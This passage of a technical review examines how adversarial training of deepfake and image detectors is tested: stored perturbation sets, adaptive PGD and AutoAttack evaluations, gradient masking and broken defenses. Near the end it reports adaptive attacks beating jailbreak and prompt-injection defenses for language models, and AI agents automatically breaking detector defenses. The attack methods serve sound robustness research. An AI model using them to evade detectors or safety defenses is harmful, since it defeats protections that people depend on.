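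| Data set and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to the same or a similar architecture | Gap to exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

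The gap to the best ordinary model exaggerates how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training, because that model may also have a better architecture or more training data. The last column is closest to the situation of developers hardening a detector they already have. It covers only 90 of the 186 models, because Bunzel found no published ordinary result for the architectures of many robust networks. The baselines also come from different papers and training recipes, so differences of a point or two mean little.

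Newer robust models lose less clean accuracy. On ImageNet, their mean clean accuracy rose from 62.6% for models published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. But the ten most robust models in each group still trail the best ordinary model by an average of 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget and 13.1 points on ImageNet.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular detector. The loss from hardening was 1.0 point on unsafe images for the similarity detector, 17.5 points on SDFace for the ResNet and 49 points for CNNSpot. Occasionally hardening causes no loss. When Croce and colleagues compared encoders on the picture-similarity task, it raised one encoder's agreement with human judgments from 87.2% to 90.6%.

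Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Let c be the loss in clean accuracy, g the gain under attack and p the share of inputs that attackers perturb. Hardening reduces the total number of errors if

p · g > (1 − p) · c, or equivalently p > c / (c + g)

For the unsafe images, adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images by 1.0 point and raises it on perturbed images by 78.6 points, so overall accuracy improves once attackers perturb more than about 1.3% of the images. For the ResNet on SDFace, the loss is 17.45 points and the gain is 70.77 points, which gives a threshold of about 20%. If a stronger attack cut that gain in half, the threshold would rise to 33%.

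The formula treats p as fixed, but attackers are likely to perturb more of their images once they learn that doing so works. It also covers only one class at a time. On safe images, the hardened similarity detector's clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 92.2%, which adds 32,000 false alarms per million harmless images, whether or not anyone attacks.

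## Stored test sets and attacks on the retrained detector

Perturbations computed against the original detector can fail against the retrained one even if it is not robust. The retrained detector has different weights and makes different mistakes, and it may have learned to recognize the old perturbations. Accuracy on a stored perturbed test set can't separate these effects from real robustness, because the set contains no perturbations computed against the retrained detector.

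### Why old perturbations stop working

The linear detector described earlier illustrates both effects. Moving every pixel value by 8/255 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by ε·m·n ≈ 4.72 and the confidence that an image is fake from 95% to 14.5%. Suppose a developer then retrains the detector and gets new weights w′. The stored perturbation still follows the signs of the old weights w, so it lowers the new score by

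ε · (w′₁ · sign(w₁) + w′₂ · sign(w₂) + … + w′ₙ · sign(wₙ))

If all weights have the absolute size m and a share a of them kept their sign, this equals ε·m·n·(2a − 1). For an image that the new detector also scores at 95% before any attack, the results are:

| Weights that kept their sign | Confidence under the stored perturbation | Confidence under a fresh attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
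| 75% | 64% | 14.5% |
| 60% | 88% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 95% | 14.5% |

A fresh attack follows the new signs, so it always lowers the score by the full 4.72. The stored perturbation does not lower the score of the retrained detector in the last row, but that detector is just as vulnerable to a fresh attack as it was before retraining.

Training on the old perturbations pushes the detector toward that last row. Those perturbations become harmless once the sum in parentheses is zero, which is a single condition on 150,528 weights. The detector can lower its loss further because the attack adds one pattern to every fake image and the opposite pattern to every genuine one, so it can treat the first pattern as a sign of forgery. It then gives perturbed fakes higher scores than clean ones. Recomputing the perturbations during training makes this shortcut much harder to learn, because the pattern changes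 with the weights.

In deep networks the perturbation differs from image to image, but attacks still leave recognizable traces. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) studied detectors that look for intrusions in network traffic records. Alatawi ran eight attacks on one neural network and used the resulting records to train and test other models. A separate classifier identified with 97% accuracy which attack had produced a record, and its F1 score was 1.00 for both PGD and FGSM.

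Alatawi's defense used these traces deliberately, by adding "adversarial" as a third class in training. The average attack success rate was 56% against ordinary models and 3% against an ensemble trained this way. Alatawi limits the finding to perturbations transferred from the one surrogate network. The experiments did not include an attack aimed at the finished ensemble, which would have to avoid resembling any of the eight known kinds of attack.

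Retraining with a new random seed can produce a large apparent gain even without adversarial training. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews and attacked it with TextFooler and PWWS, which both replace words with synonyms. They then fine-tuned BERT again on the same data, changing only the random seed, and averaged the figures for the new models over two seeds.

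| Texts and attack | First model | New models, stored texts | New models, fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reviews, TextFooler | 3.5% | 76.4% | 2.1% |
| Full reviews, PWWS | 23.4% | 67.8% | 27.9% |
| Single sentences, TextFooler | 5.7% | 45.6% | 3.2% |
| Single sentences, PWWS | 19.2% | 45.3% | 19.5% |

On the stored TextFooler reviews, accuracy rose by 73 points although nobody had tried to make the model robust. Models that Si and colleagues trained on perturbed texts also did well on stored sets but poorly under fresh attacks. For example, this training raised BERT's accuracy on full reviews under a fresh TextFooler attack only from 1.6% to 3.1%. Some earlier papers on text defenses did not state which kind of test they used, so Si and colleagues had to email the researchers to ask.

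Their experiment suggests a control that takes little extra work. A developer with a stored test set can retrain the ordinary detector with a new seed and score it on the same files. Adversarial training can account only for improvement beyond the gain from this retraining, and even that remainder may consist of learned traces.

A new seed probably has less effect for images. TextFooler stops as soon as the model makes a mistake, so its texts lie just beyond the old model's decision boundary, and a slight shift of the boundary can put them back on the correct side. PGD keeps raising the loss after the first mistake, and its perturbations usually fool even deepfake detectors of a different design, as Serrano and colleagues' transfer attacks showed. If such perturbations almost never fool a retrained detector of the same design, new weights alone are unlikely to be the reason.

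### Five deepfake detectors and three attacks

Serrano and colleagues observed such a drop. Besides Xception and SPSL, they tested UCF, which separates the traces common to many forgery methods from those specific to one; RECCE, which also learns to reconstruct faces; and SRM, which uses high-frequency noise to detect forgeries. They attacked all five with PGD, FGSM and FPBA, which alters an image's frequency spectrum as well as its pixels, using a budget of 9/255 for each attack.

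For each defense, the researchers trained new detectors from scratch on 80% clean and 20% perturbed images. The study therefore tests adversarial training on precomputed perturbations rather than late fine-tuning. Because the researchers reused one stored test set, their "white-box" case tests a retrained detector on perturbations computed on the original detector of the same design, which is not a white-box attack on the retrained one.

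The table gives attack success rates in this case, averaged over the five detectors. The averages after training come from the results for each detector in the paper's appendix.

| Perturbations used in training | PGD test images | FGSM test images | FPBA test images | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% | 85.7% |
| PGD | 0.1% | 31.1% | 29.5% | 20.2% |
| FGSM | 50.6% | 0.4% | 43.4% | 31.5% |
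| FPBA | 52.3% | 32.1% | 1.4% | 28.6% |
| All three | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 1.1% |

Serrano and colleagues write that PGD training reduced the attack success rate from 99.6% to 20.2%, but this compares the rate for PGD alone before the training with the mean over all three attacks after it. The mean fell from 85.7% to 20.2%, and the rate for PGD alone fell from 99.6% to 0.1%.

That 0.1% measures robustness to PGD alone. FGSM is the weaker attack on the original detectors, but after PGD training its images succeeded about 300 times as often as PGD's. A detector that resisted every change of up to 9/255 would resist both. In each row with a single training attack, the success rate is close to zero for that attack and at least 29% for the other two. Serrano and colleagues likewise conclude that the detectors learn the artifacts of one attack and that what they learn does not carry over to others.

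The two pixel attacks leave different noise. FGSM moves almost every value up or down by exactly 9 levels, whereas the short PGD search changes many values by fewer than 9. A detector could learn to handle PGD's noise without becoming less sensitive to FGSM's.

Because all three attacks stay within the same budget, an attacker may use whichever works best. The worst-case error of a detector is therefore at least the highest of its three rates, not their mean. For the PGD-trained detectors, the highest rates were:

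| Detector | Highest success rate | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Xception | 10.9% | FPBA |
| UCF | 37.9% | FPBA |
| SPSL | 42.7% | FGSM |
| SRM | 40.2% | FGSM |
| RECCE | 41.4% | FGSM |

These average 34.6%, so average robust accuracy on the attacked images is at most 65.4%. A tester could lower this limit without computing new perturbations by counting an image as an error if any of its stored versions fools the detector. A new attack on the retrained detectors could lower it much further, but Serrano and colleagues didn't run one.

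Training on all three attacks brought every attack's success rate below 2%, but those detectors had seen every kind of perturbation in the test. Serrano and colleagues also trained detectors on two attacks and tested them on the third. The omitted attack succeeded 29.7% of the time when it was PGD or FGSM and 35.7% when it was FPBA. Against detectors trained on PGD alone, FPBA succeeded less often, 29.5% of the time. The 1.1% in the last row is therefore a poor guide to how the detectors would perform against a fourth attack.

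Before adversarial training, perturbations made on a detector's own original version succeeded 85.7% of the time, and those made on the other four detectors succeeded 68.7% of the time. After PGD training, these rates fell to 20.2% and 34.2%. The detectors had apparently become especially good at handling perturbations from the source used in their training. When the training images included PGD perturbations from several detectors, the success rate of perturbations made on the other four detectors fell to 14.4%.

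PGD training also did not lower the AUC on clean images, where it went from 95.4% to 95.5%. Gaining real robustness usually reduces performance on clean images, so this is a weak sign that the training changed little except the response to particular perturbations.

### Images from a different collection

All these results come from FaceForensics++, the collection that also supplied the training images. Serrano and colleagues repeated the test on Celeb-DF-v2, which uses a different face-swapping method, without training either the original or the retrained detectors on its images.

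| Source of the perturbations | Mean success rate, ordinary training | Mean success rate, PGD training | Reported mitigation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector of the same design | 53.0% | 58.4% | +10.3% |
| The four other original detectors | 55.8% | 59.9% | +10.2% |

The retrained detectors lost their protection and made slightly more errors than the ordinary ones. An error rate of 58% to 60% is worse than chance. Some of these errors would occur without any attack, since the ordinary detectors' AUC on clean images from this collection was only 79.8%. But PGD training raised the AUC to 81.7%, so worse performance on clean images doesn't explain the extra errors. The rates are means over three attacks, and the paper gives no breakdown for the retrained detectors, so PGD images may still have failed to fool them while the other two kinds succeeded more often.

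The mitigation rates reported for these averages have the wrong sign, because attacks succeeded more often after training. Applying the definition to the two success rates in each row gives −10.2% and −7.3%.

The likely reason is that Serrano and colleagues averaged the mitigation rates of individual detectors and attacks. If adversarial training lowered one attack success rate from 20% to 5% and raised another from 80% to 100%, the mitigation rates would be +75% and −25%. Their average would be +25%, even though the mean success rate rose from 50% to 52.5%. The success rates themselves are a better guide, because averaging the ratios gives too much weight to attacks that rarely worked before adversarial training.

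### The earlier DUMBer study

The deepfake benchmark adapts a design from *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023). That paper reports about 13,000 tests in which attacker and defender could differ in data source, model architecture and class balance. These mismatches made attacks noticeably less successful.

Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) added adversarial training to this design in *DUMB and DUMBer*. They used three simple tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, they trained 240 models, combining two image sources, three architectures, four class balances and ten training methods. They then ran about 130,000 evaluations of the models against seven computed attacks and six ordinary distortions, such as blur.

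This study too used stored perturbations, all computed on models without adversarial training. In 20.5% of the comparisons, the adversarially trained model was more vulnerable than the ordinary one, with an average mitigation rate of −35.9%. That average overstates the harm because about 73% of these failures involved attacks that had originally succeeded less than 20% of the time, and an increase from 2% to 4% counts as −100%. Among failures where the attack had originally succeeded more than 80% of the time, the average mitigation rate was only −2.7%.

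Marchiori and colleagues emphasize that failures were concentrated where attacker and defender differed most. The two cases with the most failures accounted for 32.0% and 28.7% of the total, while fully matched models accounted for only 1.6%. But these shares partly reflect the number of tests in each case. Each target model faced perturbations from 24 source models. Six of these fell into each of those two cases, and only one matched the target in every respect.

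Some of the pattern remains after allowing for this. Two thirds of the 24 source models had a different architecture, but they accounted for 81% of the failures. In the deepfake study, PGD training also helped least against perturbations from other architectures. Adversarial training in both studies worked best against perturbations similar to those in the training data.

### What an attacker without access can do

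Stored sets take little compute and give every model identical inputs. They also work with detectors that output only a verdict, and they represent a common kind of attacker, one with access only to public models.

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, argue that defenders should concentrate on attackers who use public models, because companies can refuse the access that white-box attacks require and can detect or limit repeated queries, but can't stop anyone from using public models. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore trained image classifiers on PGD perturbations computed in advance on three or four public models. They tested each classifier with 264 combinations of 24 public models and 11 attacks and reported its accuracy under the most successful combination. The last column below shows results for Square, an attack that repeatedly queries the target instead of using gradients.

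| CIFAR-10 classifier | Clean accuracy | Strongest of 264 transfer attacks | Square, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Best comparable model with standard adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 8.8% |

PubDef resists a wide range of transfer attacks, though it was trained on only four of the 264 combinations. Its accuracy under the strongest of those four was 90.3%, barely higher than under the strongest of all 264. But white-box PGD with enough steps reduced its accuracy to 0%. A classifier can therefore do very well on hundreds of stored test sets and still have no robust accuracy.

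The ranking of defenses also depends on the attack. PubDef is 20 points more accurate than standard adversarial training under transfer attacks, but almost 60 points less accurate under Square, a query attack. The gap under Square almost closed when Sitawarin and colleagues defended both models by adding random noise to their inputs, a known defense against query attacks.

The PubDef paper recommends its defense only where the model's weights can stay secret, which rules out a scam-page detector that runs inside a browser. It also warns that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate model and get past the defense.

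### RAID and what a failed test reveals

*RAID* is a stored test set for detectors of AI-generated images, built to fool detectors that its makers have never seen. They took 4,800 real images and generated 19,200 counterparts with four image generators. They then perturbed all 24,000 images with each of three attacks at each of three budgets (8/255, 16/255 and 32/255), producing 216,000 perturbed images.

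To make the perturbations transfer, RAID's developers attacked seven detectors at once. Each step follows the sign of the average gradient:

δ ← Π( δ + α · sign( (∇L₁ + ∇L₂ + … + ∇L₇) / 7 ) )

Here Lₖ is the loss of detector k, and Π includes clipping pixel values to their valid range. The attack takes only ten steps because a longer search tends to overfit these seven detectors and transfer less well.

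RAID measures success as the relative drop in AUC, so its percentages aren't comparable with Serrano and colleagues' shares of misclassified images:

success = 100 · (clean AUC − AUC under attack) / clean AUC

Preliminary experiments showed why a stored test set needs more than one surrogate. Perturbations of size 16/255 computed on UnivFD, which uses a CLIP encoder, lowered the AUC of CNNSpot only from 0.99 to 0.93. Perturbations of the same size computed on CNNSpot itself lowered it to 0.00. A stored set made only with UnivFD would therefore have given CNNSpot a high score even though it had no defense against direct attacks.

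Attacking several detectors together largely solves this problem. When the developers left one of the seven out and attacked the other six, the success rate on the omitted detector was between 54.7% and 97.6% at 16/255. Random noise was far less damaging. The finished set, made with all seven, gave these results on five independently trained detectors:

| Detector | Clean AUC | AUC at 16/255 | Success rate |
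|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 | 20.0% |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 | 22.1% |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 | 24.9% |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 | 62.9% |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 | 81.1% |

On four more detectors that the developers trained themselves, the success rate was between 12.6% and 27.7%. They also sent 50 perturbed generated images to each of two commercial services. Sightengine recognized 66% of the clean versions and none of the perturbed ones, while Hive's accuracy fell from 60% to 44%. The sample is small, but outsiders could hardly test such services with white-box PGD, because they don't have access to the weights.

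RAID's developers treat only failure as conclusive. A detector that fails on RAID is not robust, because the harmful images exist and anyone can download them. They call a good result "favorable but not conclusive", since a different transfer attack or a white-box attack might still succeed. Using a different stored set can also change the result. In the tests with one detector left out, PGD at 8/255 had an average success rate of 70.6%, but CWA, an attack designed for transfer, reached 85.7% with the same budget.

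How serious a failure is also depends on the perturbation budget. The developers don't describe the perturbations as imperceptible, and they measured clear structural changes to the images at 16/255 and 32/255. A detector that fails only at 32/255 may still resist changes that people would overlook.

Computing one ensemble attack took 8 hours on a single graphics card, but scoring a detector on RAID takes less than an hour. RAID is therefore a sensible first test, because it can rule out a weak detector before anyone spends time on an attack designed for that detector. It works only for detectors that were not trained on its images. Training on part of RAID and testing on the rest would repeat the design in which PGD images almost never succeeded but FGSM images still succeeded 31% of the time.

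## Testing with an adaptive attacker

Developers who want to know whether adversarial training made their detector robust have to run adaptive attacks on it themselves. Carlini and colleagues advise them to try as hard as they can to show that the defense fails, because a detector can withstand a badly run attack without being robust.

### The procedure

A thorough test has six steps:

1. State what the attacker wants, knows and can change.
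2. Attack the complete system, from the incoming file to the final decision.
3. Choose a loss that rises as the attack gets closer to success.
4. Increase the number of steps and restarts until the success rate levels off.
5. Add attacks that use no gradients and attacks computed on other models.
6. Count an input as an error if any of the attacks fooled the detector on it.

The first step in testing a deepfake detector might be to specify an attacker who has the detector's weights, can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, and wants a fake face to pass as real. Without specifying the attacker, no experiment can disprove a claim that the detector is robust.

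The second step matters because most detectors crop, resize or compress an image before passing it to the network. A perturbation computed for the network alone may not survive that processing, and the detector then looks robust. Sun and colleagues' test of the DIRE detector probably had this flaw. If a processing stage has no useful gradient, the tester can run it unchanged to get the score and use a smooth approximation of it to get the gradient. If a stage is random, the tester averages the gradient over several runs. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, describes a 2025 result on defenses that clean images with a diffusion model. Their robustness collapsed once testers computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly.

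The detector's decision threshold is also part of the system being tested. If an operator flags only images with a "fake" probability above 0.9, to keep false alarms rare, then an attack that lowers a fake image's score from 0.99 to 0.7 has succeeded. A tester who counts errors at a threshold of 0.5 would record the same attack as a failure.

The usual loss can stop an attack for purely numerical reasons. The linear deepfake detector from the first section gives a fake image a score s of 2.94, which corresponds to a probability p of 95%. For the loss −log p, the gradient is

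∇ₓL = −(1 − p) · ∇ₓs

Multiplying all the weights and the constant by 10 changes none of the detector's decisions and leaves it exactly as easy to fool, because each change to a pixel also has ten times the effect on the score. But the score s rises from 2.94 to 29.4, and 1 − p falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹³. In 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1, so the gradient of the loss becomes zero and PGD stops changing the image. Running the attack on s instead of the loss avoids this problem.

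Real networks show the same effect. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a CIFAR-10 network whose clean accuracy was 93.5%. Its accuracy was 89.5% under a form of PGD with the usual loss and 0.0% under the same algorithm with a loss that compares the class scores. Tramèr and colleagues found a deeper fault in many evaluations, which used a loss whose highest value did not correspond to a successful attack, so even a perfect search would have failed.

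For the fourth step, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of attack iterations and checking whether more attacks succeed. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations, though one published case needed a million. They also recommend trying at least ten random starting points.

An attack's success rate can level off before the search is complete. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss often stops rising after a few steps, well below the maximum. Switching to their attack, APGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs, lowered average accuracy under attack across 43 networks from 54.8% to 54.0% with the usual loss. Changing the loss as well lowered it to 48.5%. A tester with limited time should therefore try another loss before fine-tuning the step size.

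The attack software also needs checking. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attack implementations by how close each came to the best result any of them achieved. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. An easy check is to run the same code on the original, undefended detector, where it should bring accuracy close to zero.

Attacks without gradients query the detector repeatedly and keep the changes that bring it closer to an error. They are slow, with some needing more than 100,000 queries per image, but misleading gradients can't affect them. For transfer attacks, the surrogate should resemble the finished detector as closely as possible. The detector from before adversarial training is an obvious candidate, so a stored test set perturbed against it can be one of the attacks in this step.

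### Why averages mislead

If a tester runs three attacks on 100 images that the detector classifies correctly, the first might succeed on images 1–20, the second on images 21–40 and the third on images 41–60. The average success rate is 20%, which would suggest a robust accuracy of 80% on these images. But an attacker can try all three attacks on every image and keep whichever result works, which succeeds on 60% of the images, so robust accuracy is at most 40%.

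Write sₐ(x) = 1 if attack a fools the detector on input x, and 0 otherwise. The rate to report is

worst-case success = average over x of [ maxₐ sₐ(x) ]

If all three attacks had succeeded on the same 20 images, the worst case would have been 20%. The tester can't tell these situations apart from the separate success rates, and so has to keep the result for each image. In general, the worst case lies between the highest single rate and the sum of the rates. For the PGD-trained deepfake detectors that Serrano and colleagues tested, the average success rate was 20.2%, but the worst case could be anywhere from 34.6% to 60.7%, even on the stored images.

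In Croce and Hein's results, one CIFAR-10 network had accuracies of 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4% under their four attacks, an average of 43.0%. When they counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all four attacks, accuracy was 18.5%.

### AutoAttack and its blind spots

Those four attacks make up AutoAttack, which needs no tuning:

- **APGD with the usual loss** takes 100 steps. The step size starts at twice the budget and halves whenever progress stalls, and the search then resumes from the best point so far.
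- **APGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR)** uses a loss that stays the same if someone rescales the class scores. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification, which counts as a success if it fits the budget.
- **Square** is a random search with up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers on defenses and measured lower accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but one case. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defense, not as the strongest possible attack.

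AutoAttack does not fit a two-class detector as it stands. If zᵢ is the score for class i and y is the correct class, the basic DLR loss is

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. A detector that only distinguishes real from fake has no third score, and the version in AutoAttack needs a fourth. That component most often gave the lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so leaving it out weakens the test considerably. The tester can use the plain difference between the two scores instead. Anyone who reports AutoAttack results for a two-class detector should explain how they handled this.

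AutoAttack results also don't show how much more a stronger attack could achieve. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, estimated this by running a large pool of attacks and taking the smallest successful perturbation for each image. In the ℓ∞ norm, AutoAttack achieved at least 98% of the pool's combined effect, measured over the whole range of budgets, on each of 13 held-out models. Their own ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of the 13. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack is therefore close to the best that known general-purpose attacks can do.

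They also found that model rankings depend on the perturbation budget, ε. When they varied ε, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking. A curve of accuracy against ε is therefore more informative than accuracy at a single ε.

Attacks designed for a particular defense can still find errors that AutoAttack misses. RobustBench lists the AutoAttack result for each model alongside the lowest accuracy that anyone has measured. Three of its CIFAR-10 entries add a component to a network that had already been through adversarial training:

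| Added component | Network without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, first network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Every component seems to help under AutoAttack, but every network does slightly worse with the component than without it under the best known attack. For MeanSparse, which simplifies a network's internal features, that attack used an approximate gradient for the added component. For the neural ODE, testers made perturbations against the network without the component and applied them to the network with it. The earlier figure of about 75% for RobustBench's most robust CIFAR-10 model is the AutoAttack result in the first row.

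### Signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking often shows up when a tester compares two attacks, one of which has all the other's options and more. The attack with more options should do at least as well, and if it does worse, something is wrong with the search. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists five warning signs based on this idea. The right-hand column shows the results for one adversarially trained image classifier in *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024).

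| Warning sign | Results for a classifier without it |
|---|---|
| A single step beats an iterative attack | Accuracy 76.31% after 1 step, 43.65% after 20 |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | Accuracy 59.17% under transfer, 43.65% under white-box PGD |
| Success does not reach 100% without a limit on ε | Accuracy 0% at ε = 255/255 |
| A larger budget does not raise success | Accuracy 43.65%, 10.70%, 0.49% and 0% at 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 |
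| Random sampling finds errors that PGD missed | No errors in 100 random points per image |

The last check was weak, because *Obfuscated Gradients* suggests at least 100,000 random points.

For detectors, the third sign is easy to check at a budget of 128/255, which is enough to turn any image into the same plain gray square. A detector must give all these gray squares the same answer, so its robust accuracy at that budget can't exceed 50% on a balanced test set, and a higher measured accuracy means the attack is broken.

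Singhi and colleagues' ordinary detector shows the fourth sign because it did slightly better at the larger of two budgets. In the deepfake benchmark, FGSM images succeeded where PGD images failed, but the images came from the original detectors, so this result doesn't show whether the retrained detectors mask their gradients.

The k-winners-take-all defense is a clear example of gradient masking. In each layer, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input can change which values survive, so the gradient at one point gives almost no information about nearby points. The network with 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack used this defense. Its accuracy was 32.3% under the best white-box attack and 20.4% under Square, which uses no gradients. More restarts of Square reduced it to 7.4%, according to RobustBench. Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack reduced the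 accuracy of another network with this defense to 0.16%.

The absence of these signs doesn't prove that a measurement is right. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported that iterative attacks did better than single-step ones and white-box attacks better than black-box ones, as expected. RobustBench now lists that defense at 0.28% robust accuracy. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four defenses with overestimated robustness but no signs of masking. In those cases, the gradient is accurate, but one term of the loss dominates the other and steers the attack in a poor direction. The original paper for one of the four reported 57.2% accuracy, while Croce and Hein measured 34.2%.

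### The record of broken defenses

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for spotting adversarial examples so that a system can reject them. Some of these methods train a second network, and others look for statistical differences between perturbed and ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner considered a method broken if it did no better than guessing, even when allowed to reject half of all ordinary images. Attackers who knew a method's parameters broke all ten, as did attackers who knew only how its developers had trained it. Six were much less effective than their developers believed even against attackers who did not know a detection method was in use.

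One of the ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner bypassed trained the classifier with an additional class for adversarial inputs. Alatawi's intrusion detectors use the same idea, so there is good reason to attack the finished ensemble before relying on its success against stored perturbations.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, developers tested almost none of their new defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team's own attacks still substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defenses it chose from leading conferences. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than those in the papers that introduced the defenses.

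Defenses for language models have a similar record. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks, which get a model to provide harmful information, and prompt injections, which plant malicious instructions in material the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

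These samples are not random. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, selected defenses that illustrated different ideas, though before knowing which would fail. Losses were generally smaller in Croce and Hein's larger collection, where 36 of the 49 networks lost 10 points or less. The failures were concentrated among defenses that did something unusual.

### Why PGD training held up better

Most of the defenses that survived are forms of adversarial training. The table compares the accuracy under attack reported in the original papers with the accuracy Croce and Hein measured on the same CIFAR-10 networks.

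| Defense | Original figure | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.6% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 29.4% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 18.5% |
| Restricting the hidden space | 32.3% | 0.3% |

By the original figures, PGD training ranked fourth of these five. Under AutoAttack, it ranks first.

PGD training held up against adaptive attacks for two reasons. At every update, developers attack the current weights with a multi-step search, so the network gains little from learning to resist only weak attacks, which can happen in FGSM training. PGD training also adds no component that blocks or distorts the gradient. A better white-box attack therefore lowers measured accuracy by a few points rather than to zero.

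Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations of adversarial training with another defense were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the added defense makes the training attack fail, training doesn't teach the network to resist stronger attacks. The choice of loss can matter too. Talluri describes a 2025 finding that training with the TRADES loss masks gradients at some settings. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing only with the attack used in training, because the model may have adapted to that attack specifically.

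Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen by almost 30 points since Mądry and colleagues' network, but PGD training is still far from a complete solution. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in RobustBench is 93.68% accurate on clean images and 73.71% accurate under attack at 8/255. Its developers trained it on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the ordinary data. It still misclassifies about one in five of the 32 × 32 pixel images that it originally got right after changes of at most 8 brightness levels, which most people would overlook.

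### Do real attackers have the weights?

Serrano and colleagues consider white-box attacks largely unrealistic because many operators keep their detector's weights secret. Results for Sitawarin and colleagues' PubDef classifier give this objection some support. PubDef did well under hundreds of transfer attacks but failed completely under white-box PGD, so the white-box result poorly predicts what attackers will achieve when the weights really are secret.

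However, keeping the weights secret protects a detector less than it seems to. Carlini and Wagner broke all ten methods without access to the parameters, by training their own copies on separate data and transferring the perturbations. RAID's transferred perturbations also defeated Sightengine, a commercial service. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defense may depend on a secret, as encryption depends on a key, if the defender can replace the secret easily and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. A detector's weights meet neither condition well. Replacing them means retraining the detector, and perturbations often transfer to the new version anyway. Each output also reveals something about the weights.

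An attacker who knows that the developers used adversarial training can adapt without the weights, by training a surrogate in the same way and using the detector's outputs to refine the perturbations. If real attackers lack the weights, evaluators should run an adaptive test with realistic access and report it next to the white-box result. Testing only with a stored set isn't enough, because nobody adapted its perturbations to the finished detector.

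### Automating the attacker

Adaptive testing takes expert time, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody could automate it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could do it. Their benchmark has 75 implementations of defenses for image classifiers, 51 from research code and 24 clean rewrites from a self-study course. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images and must return perturbed versions of the images within a fixed budget. It breaks a defense if the classifier's accuracy on the perturbed images is less than half its clean accuracy.

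An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises (75%) but only about 13% of the research implementations. The paper gives inconsistent counts for the second result, 6 and 9 out of 51, and 9 would be about 17%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer exercises (13) but more research implementations (11).

Most of the difficulty was in the software. Of the 51 research implementations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, ran a single-step attack on 13, and ran a successful iterative attack on 11. So 29 of its 40 failures happened before it had usable gradients. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of TensorFlow. The cost was between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model.

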